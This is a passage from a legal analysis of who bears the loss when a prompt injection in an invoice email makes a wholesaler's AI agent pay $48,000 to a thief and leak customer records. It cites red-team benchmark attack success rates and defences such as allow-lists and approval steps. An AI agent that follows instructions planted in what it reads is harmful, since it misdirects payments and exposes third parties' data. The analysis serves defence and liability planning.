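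English courts are less willing to apply this rule when the parties have no prior relationship. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and damaged the buildings next door. The House of Lords did not hold the cinema's owner liable, because the owner had no reason to expect a fire. The wholesaler's customers have a stronger claim than those neighbours because they gave the wholesaler their data. A stranger who receives a phishing email from the manipulated agent has a weaker claim than the customers, having no prior relationship with the wholesaler.

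The provider would struggle to argue that the invoice attack was unforeseeable, because leading AI companies test their models against planted instructions before releasing them, and the tests cover unintended payments and data theft. If a court finds that someone should have guarded against such an attack, the fact that it was a crime should not be much of a defence.

The company that trained the underlying model can more easily argue that it is not liable. Legal IT Insider reports the UKJT's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. The model developer could foresee attacks of this type, but not that a wholesaler would let an agent change bank details based on an email.

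### Why the $48,000 is a difficult kind of loss

The attack injured nobody and damaged no physical property. Courts in both countries usually refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, partly because such losses can spread without limit and partly because businesses can allocate them by contract. The wholesaler has a contract with the provider, so a court would probably let that contract, including any cap on liability, determine who bears the $48,000 loss. The wholesaler has no contract with the model developer, so the rule against recovering purely financial loss could defeat that claim entirely.

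Exceptions exist where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances, as an accountant does for a client. A provider that only supplied software is unlikely to fall within one, but a provider that set up the agent for the wholesaler and recommended the $50,000 limit is more likely to.

Courts disagree about whether the rule also blocks claims over stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves took the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pittsburgh medical group and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data because it had required staff to hand it over. The claim could proceed even though the loss was financial and resulted from a crime by third parties. But in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), the Seventh Circuit refused to let banks recover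 the cost of a breach at a grocery chain. In England, the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim against a hacked retailer in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), reasoning that data protection law already imposed the relevant duties.

### How often current defences fail

If a duty exists, the next issue is the standard of care. How much a deployer should rely on its agent depends partly on how often planted instructions work. AI companies now publish figures on this in the system cards for new models.

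Many of these figures come from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, which collects attacks from public competitions and keeps those that work against several models. Anthropic used it to test Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses it. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. *FrontierBreach* is an outside test in which PromptArmor inserted attacks modelled on real ones into office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in high numbers.

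| Test | Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan benchmark (OpenAI) | 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% within 15 tries; its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| Shade (Anthropic) | 40 coding scenarios, 200 tries at each | Claude Fable 5.1: 9.26% of tries, and at least one success in 31 scenarios; with extra detectors, 2.05% and 18 |
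| PromptArmor | Long office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4%; GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%; Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0%; Grok 4.5: 91.4% |

The best models have become hard to manipulate, but no single number measures how hard. Anthropic's model did better than OpenAI's on the Gray Swan benchmark, while a slightly newer Anthropic model did worse than OpenAI's in PromptArmor's test, although the margins of error there overlap. The most capable model is also not always the safest. Shade succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, in only 7 of the 40 coding scenarios.

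A score can also go out of date within weeks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 5, and that their success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. The rate for the same model was 4.8% in Anthropic's September figures, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic cautions that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Human testers can also miss many weaknesses. In OpenAI's *Unlocking self-improvement GPT-Red*, an automated attacker found a way to manipulate the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people did so in 13%.

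The provider in the invoice case could cite a more favourable figure from Anthropic's results. Attacks on agents that call tools directly, as the wholesaler's does, succeeded 0.0% of the time within 15 tries, and most of the successful attacks were on agents that operate a computer screen. This helps a provider that used a model that performs this well, but it is less helpful to one that chose a model near the bottom of PromptArmor's list. In that case, the simplest explanation for the loss may be the choice of model.

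A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a significant risk, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of companies at almost no cost. At a 0.1% success rate, 5,000 emails would produce about five successes. A typical criminal's email would probably work less often than the selected attacks in these tests, but an email refined against a particular agent would probably work more often.

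Deployers have not always had published test figures to check. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared the leading companies' documents in mid-2026 and found no published prompt injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. A wholesaler that chose its agent then could argue with some justification that it had no way to compare products.

### Precautions that work when the model fails

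The wholesaler could have prevented the loss without a better model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends controls outside the model's reasoning, which nothing the model reads can override. An ordinary program could block email to anyone not on an approved list. Another could hold every payment to a new account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

A more ambitious approach keeps untrusted text away from powerful tools. One part of the system reads the stranger's email and can extract only the invoice number and amount, while another part, which never sees the email, makes the payment. CaMeL, a design described by the Frontier Model Forum, turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so a rule can block the payment tool from receiving an account number that came from an unknown email. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL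 Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that a version for groups of agents blocked every attack in one benchmark. It also reports that, in another benchmark, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did when each agent had its own separate safeguards.

Human approval of risky actions also helps, though less reliably. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions but no attacker, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user first. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. It made almost no difference to how often Astra disclosed data it should not have. Such a policy works only if the model follows it, and planted text might lead the model to ignore it, so it is safer to have the payment system enforce approval. People also get used to approving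 requests, and the Frontier Model Forum says that users who click through them might create only the illusion of oversight.

Official guidance supports the same precautions. In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends ordinary software limits on what a system can do, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is intolerable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, before businesses used AI agents, but its control on least privilege already calls for giving "processes acting on behalf of users" only the access their assigned tasks require. The catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies but not for wholesalers, though a court can use it as evidence of reasonable practice.

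American courts often weigh precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by its size, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the wholesaler's suppliers change their bank details 20 times a year, and confirming each change by telephone costs $10 in staff time, for a total of $200 a year. If the calls would stop the fraud, they are worth making whenever the yearly chance of losing $48,000 this way is above about 0.4%. The wholesaler would need very good evidence that the chance is lower. L should also include the harm to other people.

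Evidence that other wholesalers skip the calls would not help much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the Second Circuit still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Whether an unfixable flaw excuses the provider

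OpenAI and the NCSC have both said that a complete fix for prompt injection is unlikely. A provider can use this in its defence, since negligence law does not require the impossible. If every model sometimes follows planted text, a single failure does not prove that the provider built its model carelessly. A claimant can use the same point against whoever gave the agent its powers, because nobody should connect a component to a bank account without some other protection when it has a known weakness that is unlikely to be fully fixed.

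Both arguments are sound, because they concern different decisions. Under the first, the provider is excused only for the weakness that remains after it has chosen a suitable model and added the usual defences. The provider also designed the harness and the default settings. It could have shipped the agent with changes to bank details switched off, and given buyers figures on how often attacks succeed. These choices matter more because the model cannot be fixed.

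The second argument can be taken too far. An agent that may spend $200 a month on stationery is exposed to the same attack, but the possible loss is small and the agent saves staff time. As attacks succeed less often, more permissions will become reasonable. A deployer that relied on a recent attack success rate of 0.0% for a similar agent has a respectable defence, at least for modest payments to suppliers it already pays.

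The invoice case is not close to that line. Careful businesses phoned suppliers to confirm new bank details long before they had AI agents, because forged invoices fool clerks too. The wholesaler dropped a precaution it would have expected of a bookkeeper and relied on a system publicly known to be prone to following strangers' instructions. Khanna would impose a duty on deployers to take reasonable precautions against planted instructions and to oversee agents more closely if they can act in high-risk industries. Existing negligence law seems able to impose the duty to take precautions without a new statute.

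If the provider was also careless, most American states would divide the loss by fault. If a jury found the provider 40% responsible and the wholesaler 60%, the wholesaler would recover $19,200 in some states. In many others it would recover nothing, because they bar a claimant who was more at fault than the defendant.

### What regulators have treated as careless security

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case over an earlier injection attack in 2003. The clothing company Guess had told customers that its website kept their information encrypted, but a visitor used SQL injection to read credit card numbers in plain text. The FTC alleged that the site had been vulnerable to commonly known attacks of this type, and Guess agreed to set up a security program with regular independent reviews.

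Khanna reads the settlement as placing the duty to defend against SQL injection on developers, and suggests that developers of AI agents may owe a similar duty. The settlement is a weaker precedent than this reading implies, because the FTC alleged that Guess had made false promises about security, and a settlement creates no rule that binds courts. Guess also ran the website itself, which makes it more like the wholesaler than the provider. Programmers already had a reliable fix for SQL injection, so failing to use it was easier to criticize.

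*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) is more useful because it did not depend only on a false promise. Hackers entered the hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card data belonging to more than 619,000 customers. The Third Circuit rejected Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack the business itself, holding that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if someone else causes it more directly. The law on unfair practices also requires comparing costs and benefits, much like Hand's formula. After the first break-in, Wyndham could hardly claim that the next two were unforeseeable, and a deployer that left its settings unchanged after one manipulated payment would be in a similar position.

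Neither case gives the wholesaler or its customers anything to sue on, because only the FTC can enforce the statute it used.

#### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does let individuals sue. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and Article 82 gives anyone harmed by an infringement a right to compensation, for distress as well as financial loss. The GDPR would apply if the wholesaler were based in the EU or sold to people there, and the UK has kept a similar law.

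In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Bulgaria's tax agency, after hackers had published data on millions of people. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organization holding the data must prove it was adequate. The hackers' crime excuses the organization only if the organization proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm. A person's well-founded fear that their data will be misused can count as harm.

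For customers of the wholesaler, this is much better than American negligence law. They would not have to establish a duty or get around the rule on financial loss, and the wholesaler would have to justify its agent's permissions. When the UK's data protection regulator fined British Airways £20 million in 2020, it thought the airline should, among other measures, have limited users' access to what their roles required. The attacker had entered with a supplier's valid login.

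The provider might be liable too, if it handled the records on the wholesaler's behalf. Under Article 82, it would be liable if it broke its own duties under the Regulation or acted "outside or contrary to" the wholesaler's lawful instructions. If an agent on the provider's servers follows instructions in a stranger's text, the provider has arguably acted outside the wholesaler's instructions. The provider would reply that the company itself had followed them and that its software had malfunctioned. No court is known to have ruled on this.

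#### American customers

In the United States, customers' claims depend more on where they live and what the records contained. Under California's consumer privacy statute, a person can claim between $107 and $799 without proving financial loss if a business's poor security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data. Claims by 2,000 customers would total between $214,000 and about $1.6 million, far more than the stolen payment. But the statute applies only to fairly large businesses and firms that deal heavily in data. The right to sue covers sensitive items such as social security numbers, or an email address with its password, but not names and order histories.

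### California's rule against blaming the AI

AB 316, the California statute that bars the defence that an AI caused harm autonomously, covers the model developer, the provider and the wholesaler. It creates no new claim, so a customer still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Its main effect is to stop the provider from arguing that the model's own unpredictable choice to obey the hidden text was a separate cause, for which no company was responsible. The model's behaviour instead counts as part of what the defendants put into use. English law may reach the same result without a statute. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* expects English judges to be unimpressed by the argument that "the AI did it" and to look at duty, foreseeability and reasonable care.

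The wholesaler can still blame the attacker, but in California, if it is even partly liable to a customer who lost money, it may have to pay the full amount because the attacker is unlikely to contribute. Defendants there who share responsibility for an injury are each liable for all of the claimant's economic loss, and only damages for things like distress depend on each one's share of fault.

### The EU's new product liability directive

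Under product liability, a claimant can succeed against a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution. In Europe, Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was covered.

The new directive expressly makes software a product, and its recitals include AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The provider of the wholesaler's agent is therefore a manufacturer, and the model developer may be liable as the maker of a component. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

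A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of any ability to keep learning, and safety-related cybersecurity requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will supply many of these requirements when its main duties begin in December 2027. One is that, where applicable, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If read literally, this requirement could be hard to meet for every agent that reads outside text.

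Several provisions would suit the victim of a manipulated agent:

- Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability does not fall because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.
- A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Everyone in the industry knows about prompt injection, and it is no defence under this rule that nobody can cure it.
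- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows it is likely.
- The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that come from its later updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

The provider's main defence would be that nobody is entitled to expect a model to resist all planted text, since public authorities have said that no model can. A claimant would do better to criticize the whole product, including what it lets the model do unchecked.

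#### Why the directive does not cover the $48,000

None of this helps the wholesaler, because only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive and the wholesaler is a company. The directive also covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, purely financial loss does not by itself create liability, so the claim of the homeowner whose agent paid a fake builder would fail even though she is a consumer.

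The wholesaler's customers would also struggle to claim under the directive, because the attacker copied their records without destroying or corrupting them, and the recitals exclude privacy infringements. A customer could claim if the leak caused a medically recognized psychological injury, which the directive counts as personal injury, but she would have to show that the defect caused it. Otherwise, customers have to rely on the GDPR.

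The directive would be much more useful if planted text caused a family's AI agent to delete their photographs, or to turn off the heating in January so that the pipes burst. The family could then claim for the lost data or the damaged house. But most of the known harm from manipulated agents so far is financial, and the directive leaves that to other law.

#### National laws

The directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states must have in place by December 9. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts there would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows, and the injured person might have a claim against the state.

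An agent that the wholesaler bought in the summer of 2026 falls under the old rules, even if the attack comes in 2027. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and an update that replaces the underlying model may well be a substantial modification.

### American product liability and the AI LEAD Act

Product liability in the United States comes mainly from state law, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the app's design go ahead. Even where software counts as a product, the wholesaler faces the same obstacle as in negligence, because most courts have left a commercial buyer's purely financial losses to contract since the Supreme Court's decision in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica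 Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress as *S. 2937* (2025), would remove that obstacle. It would make every AI system a product under federal law. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so a stolen payment would count as harm, unlike in Europe.

A developer would be liable for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. It would be liable on the last ground even if it had taken care. A claimant who challenges the design must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. That suits a case about a manipulated agent, because the alternative could be a harness that holds changes to bank details for approval and need not be a model that never follows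 planted text. The claim about warnings looks weaker, because a developer need not warn of a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user. A provider would argue that every business now knows about prompt injection, and the wholesaler would argue that few know how often it works.

The wholesaler might still be unable to sue. The bill defines a claimant as any "person", which includes companies, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section that creates the right to sue mentions only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals, and classes of individuals. A court could read "individual" broadly to fit the headings, but under the word's ordinary meaning, the wholesaler has no claim of its own for the $48,000 it lost. Congress would need to correct the wording to let companies sue.

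The wholesaler's customers are individuals and could sue the provider, but their claim against the wholesaler is less promising. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that a deployer counts as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The provider intended the agent to pay invoices and read email, so granting those permissions carelessly would not be enough by itself to make the wholesaler a developer. The wholesaler could still be held liable in place of a provider that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the provider. Customers could also bring a negligence claim under state law, because the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict.

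The bill's prospects are uncertain. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, quotes him comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* finds it unclear whether the administration would support it, since an executive order has made it federal policy to keep burdens on AI developers low. If Congress passed the bill, it would apply to any lawsuit filed afterwards, even one over an earlier attack.

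## How contract terms move the loss between the parties

Even if a court finds that the provider should have built a safer agent, the wholesaler may recover only a fraction of its $48,000. The two companies have a contract, and contracts for AI services usually make the customer responsible for what the agent does and limit the provider's liability. The provider has a similar contract with the model developer, and the wholesaler has accepted terms from the platforms its agent uses.

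### What providers' standard terms provide

OpenAI and Google have added clauses that make users responsible for what agents do. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, users are responsible for the actions agents take, the content they share and the transactions they make on users' behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and monitor their accounts. The December 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms for businesses makes the customer "solely responsible" for configuring agents, authorizing their access, supervising them, "and for all actions they perform". Google's consumer help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, makes users responsible for the browser agent's actions, including unexpected purchases.

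None of these clauses makes an exception for an agent that followed a stranger's instructions. Between customer and provider, their effect is close to the permission reading from agency law, under which a user is responsible for everything its settings allow. A customer on OpenAI's terms could still argue that a payment to a thief was not made "on your behalf", but that argument is much weaker under Google's terms, which refer to all actions.

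The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for customers outside Europe. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on October 8. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for consumers, date from January 1. The column on OpenAI's business agreement describes the May 2025 text. ConductAtlas reports that the current version, from January 2026, keeps the same cap.

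| | OpenAI, business | OpenAI, consumer | Anthropic, business | Anthropic, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the agent's actions | Customer | User | Customer, for all activity under its account | User, for all "Actions" |
| Cap on the company's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
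| Losses excluded | Indirect loss, including lost profits | Indirect loss, including lost profits and data | Indirect loss, including lost profits and data | All damages, direct or indirect, as far as the law allows |
| Outsiders' claims that the company covers | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property | None |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Those about its content, applications or misuse | For business users, any that arise from their use | Those about its inputs or misuse | Any that arise from the user's use |
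| Outside causes | No liability for third-party content or security failures it causes | No responsibility for third-party services or their output | No liability for failures due to events beyond its control | No responsibility for loss from third-party content |

These clauses do not mention prompt injection, although both companies discuss it when they release new models. Anthropic's consumer terms come closest by warning that actions may not "operate as you intended". A company could cite that sentence as proof that the user accepted the risk. The user would answer that a general warning about errors does not disclose that a stranger can redirect the agent.

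Other companies' caps are similar. Perplexity caps its liability to consumers at six months' payments or $100, whichever is more (ConductAtlas, *Liability Cap*), and its liability to developers at 12 months' fees (ConductAtlas, *Aggregate Liability Cap*). According to Terms.Law (2026), a consumer can usually recover at most $200 from Google under its general terms. If the American homeowner whose agent paid $48,000 to a fake builder had a subscription of $20 a month, the cap would be $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic.

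Customers often have even less protection when they use new features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less, and OpenAI's business agreement excludes liability for beta services altogether. Companies often release agent features as betas or experiments, so a business that adopts one early may have almost no claim against the provider if an attacker manipulates it.

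### The invoice case with a cap of $12,000

Suppose the wholesaler pays its provider $1,000 a month under terms like Anthropic's commercial ones. The cap is then $12,000, so at least $36,000 of the stolen payment stays with the wholesaler, however careless the provider was. If a jury put 40% of the fault on the provider, the cap would reduce the wholesaler's recovery from $19,200 to $12,000. The cap applies to all losses from the attack combined, so if the wholesaler also spent $15,000 on investigators and on notifying its customers, it would recover nothing more.

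The wholesaler may not even get the $12,000. It has to show that the provider broke a duty, and standard terms disclaim most promises about how well the service works. It also has to show that the stolen money is a direct loss. The provider would argue that the direct loss from a faulty bookkeeping agent is the value of the bookkeeping, and that money lost to a thief is an indirect consequence. The wholesaler would answer that paying the wrong person is the most direct way a payment agent can fail. The wholesaler's argument seems better, but a short definition of "direct loss" in the contract would have avoided the dispute.

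The liability cap in OpenAI's business agreement does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. If OpenAI breaches its own security commitments, the customer can also claim indirect losses, but the cap still applies. To do so, the customer would have to prove that the model's vulnerability to planted text breached those commitments, which would be hard if nobody had broken into OpenAI's systems.

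#### The provider's contract with the model developer

The provider faces the same limits when it tries to pass its losses on. Suppose it pays a model developer $200,000 a year, and one email campaign costs 50 of the provider's customers $48,000 each, or $2.4 million in total. With a cap of $12,000 per customer, the provider owes them at most $600,000, and it can recover at most $200,000 from the model developer.

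Indemnities, promises to cover someone else's liability to outsiders, can even move losses in the opposite direction. Anthropic's commercial terms require a business customer to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs, and the cap does not limit this duty. When the harness puts the attacker's email into the prompt, that email arguably becomes an input. If one of the wholesaler's customers sued Anthropic over the leaked records, Anthropic could therefore ask the provider to pay. The duty does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of contract, but the clause does not list ordinary negligence as an exception. OpenAI's business agreement covers claims related to the customer's own applications, a category that more clearly includes the provider's agent.

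### Platform terms that restrict agents

The wholesaler's agent also acts on platforms that have their own rules. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has prohibited agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Amazon's conditions for shoppers do not allow robots and similar tools for gathering data, and since March 2026 its agreement with sellers has required AI agents to identify themselves and to stop if Amazon asks. Amazon (2025) gave a reason for such rules in a letter telling Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of the store. It argued that agents that buy for customers must operate transparently so that a service can monitor them and restrict conduct that harms its customers.

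A user who ignores these terms may breach the contract even when hacking law does not apply. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to enforce its terms against users. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a platform might also sue for unfair competition or for trespass to chattels (interference with its property).

A deceived user also has less protection under contract law. The wholesaler's best defence under the CFAA is that it did not know what its agent was doing. That defence fails against a contract claim, because breach generally requires no intent. If hidden text made the agent place orders on a site that bans automated buying, the wholesaler would be in breach even though it did not know about them. The site would still have to prove its loss, which might be small. The site would more likely close the account than sue, and for a wholesaler that sells through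 the site, this could cost more than $48,000.

A dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a data company that collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, shows what contract claims can yield. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but when the case returned to the district court, the judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended that December in a consent judgment (a court order on terms the parties have agreed) with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. The figure is a rough guide at best, because the parties settled on it and no court measured LinkedIn's loss. hiQ had also built a business on the data, and one shopper's agent would not cause a comparable loss.

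A platform may prefer to sue the agent's maker, which has more money but has not necessarily accepted the platform's terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. He also worries that ordinary users could face legal claims for not checking whether each website allowed their visit. Agents make that problem worse, since one request to find a cheap heater might take an agent to 40 websites whose terms the user never sees.

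### Limits on what the terms can do

#### People who never agreed

A contract generally binds only the parties to it. The wholesaler's 2,000 customers did not accept the provider's terms, so the $12,000 cap does not limit any claim they have against the provider for negligence or under data protection law. The EU's product liability directive also prevents a manufacturer from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract.

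Companies can still extend the *benefit* of a liability cap to others. OpenAI's consumer terms extend its liability limits to its affiliates and suppliers. A provider could write a similar clause for its model developer. The same cap would then limit what the wholesaler could recover if it sued the developer directly.

#### Consumers

European law protects consumers most. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a term the parties did not negotiate individually does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her disadvantage. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies a similar test, and also stops a business from excluding its duty to provide services with reasonable care. A 2019 EU directive requires digital services to be as secure as consumers can reasonably expect for services of that type, but leaves damages to national law.

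OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* reflect these rules. They set no cap on liability to consumers, preserve their statutory rights and let them sue in their local courts. OpenAI accepts responsibility for loss that its breach causes, or that was reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to the terms. A homeowner in Leeds whose agent paid a fake builder could argue that the industry had foreseen this kind of loss. OpenAI would point to its clause making her responsible for transactions made on her behalf. A British court would read any ambiguity in her favour and could refuse to apply the clause if it found the clause unfair.

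She would lose much of this protection if she used the same account for her catering firm. An addendum for business use restores the cap of 12 months' fees or $100 and replaces her local law and courts with California's.

American consumers mostly rely on unconscionability, a doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. California courts consider how the contract was made, including any pressure or surprise, and how one-sided its terms are. A homeowner could argue that she clicked through a form she could not change and that $240 is a trivial remedy for a $48,000 loss. The company would reply that low caps are normal for a $20 subscription and that it printed this one in capital letters. American courts enforce many such caps, so her prospects are uncertain.

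#### Businesses

The wholesaler has fewer protections, and they vary more from country to country. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court reject an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms even if the customer is a business. The court considers factors such as the supplier's resources and its ability to get insurance. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software made a council overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, but the courts refused to apply the cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a cap between two experienced companies that had negotiated parts of their deal.

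Germany is stricter, and its Civil Code subjects standard terms between businesses to a fairness test. Its courts do not usually let a supplier limit liability for its essential duties to less than the typical foreseeable loss, so a cap of one year's fees would often fail. The court then strikes out the whole clause instead of reducing it to a lawful level, which leaves the supplier with unlimited liability. The test does not apply to terms the parties have genuinely bargained over, so a German provider has good reason to negotiate its cap individually.

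Much of this depends on which country's law governs the contract. Anthropic's commercial terms choose Irish law for British and German customers, so a British wholesaler usually could not invoke the 1977 Act against Anthropic, and a German one would struggle to use the Civil Code. A local provider that sells under local law remains subject to these statutes.

For most other business customers, including American ones, Anthropic's terms apply California law. A business there can argue that a term is unconscionable, as a farming company successfully did in *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), but courts are less willing to accept this argument from a company than from a consumer. A California statute also prevents a party from contracting out of liability for its own fraud or willful injury. The state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rules out caps as well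 as complete exclusions. A provider that merely failed to stop planted text has not injured anyone willfully, so its cap would probably still apply.

### Clauses worth negotiating

A wholesaler that spends $12,000 a year has little hope of changing OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard contract. A smaller provider that wants the wholesaler's business may be more willing to negotiate.

#### Permissions and approvals

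The contract should list which accounts the agent may use, how much it may spend and which records it may change. The wholesaler wants the list to bind the provider, so that if the agent edits bank details when the list allows only payments, it has not performed as promised. The provider will say that customers connect the accounts and change the settings themselves, so last year's list is weak evidence of the agent's current permissions. A schedule that is updated whenever the settings change, and that keeps earlier versions, would meet both concerns. The wholesaler should also ask for a statement of purpose, such as paying genuine debts to named suppliers, to support its argument that a payment to a thief fell outside the agreed use.

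Approval steps can also affect who bears the loss. When Google's Chrome agent shops for someone, the user has to press the buy button, as 9to5Google (2026) reports. A wholesaler could ask for a similar step before the agent changes bank details, pays a new account or exports customer data. The provider will reasonably want the customer to bear the loss if the customer switches that step off. The wholesaler should worry more about what the approval screen shows. An employee who sees only a familiar supplier's name and an amount is unlikely to notice a new account number, yet the provider will later treat her click as consent. A fair clause would make the provider responsible if the step fails to appear or omits the change, and the customer responsible for approving what the screen showed.

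#### Security duties

No sensible provider will promise that its agent will never follow planted instructions. The wholesaler could ask for a maximum attack success rate on a named test, but the provider can fairly object that tests change within months and measure different things. A promise of "reasonable security" is too vague, and the parties would have to argue afterwards about what was reasonable.

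Specific controls outside the model are easier to agree on and to check. The provider could promise to have the harness block payments to unapproved accounts, to test each new model against planted instructions before switching to it, and to give the customer the results. In its business agreement, OpenAI already promises that its services will materially match their documentation, and it supplies independent audit reports once a year on request. A wholesaler offered a similar promise should make sure the documentation describes the controls it relies on.

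#### Notice and logs

Standard terms require customers to report unauthorized access or a compromised account promptly. In the invoice case nobody broke into an account, so the clause should define an incident to include manipulation of the agent. It should also require the provider to report incidents to customers. If the provider learns that an email is redirecting its agents, a warning within hours could let the wholesaler recall a payment before the attacker's bank accepts it. The provider will worry that early reports are often wrong and that a warning may look like an admission of fault, so the contract can allow brief, provisional notices that admit no fault. In Europe, a provider that handles personal data for a customer must report a breach of that data without undue delay, regardless of the contract.

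The wholesaler also needs the right to copy the agent's prompts, outputs and tool calls, and to have the provider preserve them after an incident. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms send disputes to arbitration, where a party often has less power to demand documents than in court. The provider can reasonably object that logs are expensive to store and may reveal its instructions to the model or information about other customers. It could limit storage to a year and remove other customers' data. The wholesaler should ask for the logs before it cancels the service, because the provider may delete them afterwards. OpenAI's agreement, for example, generally requires OpenAI to delete a customer's content within 30 days of termination.

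#### A separate cap for security failures

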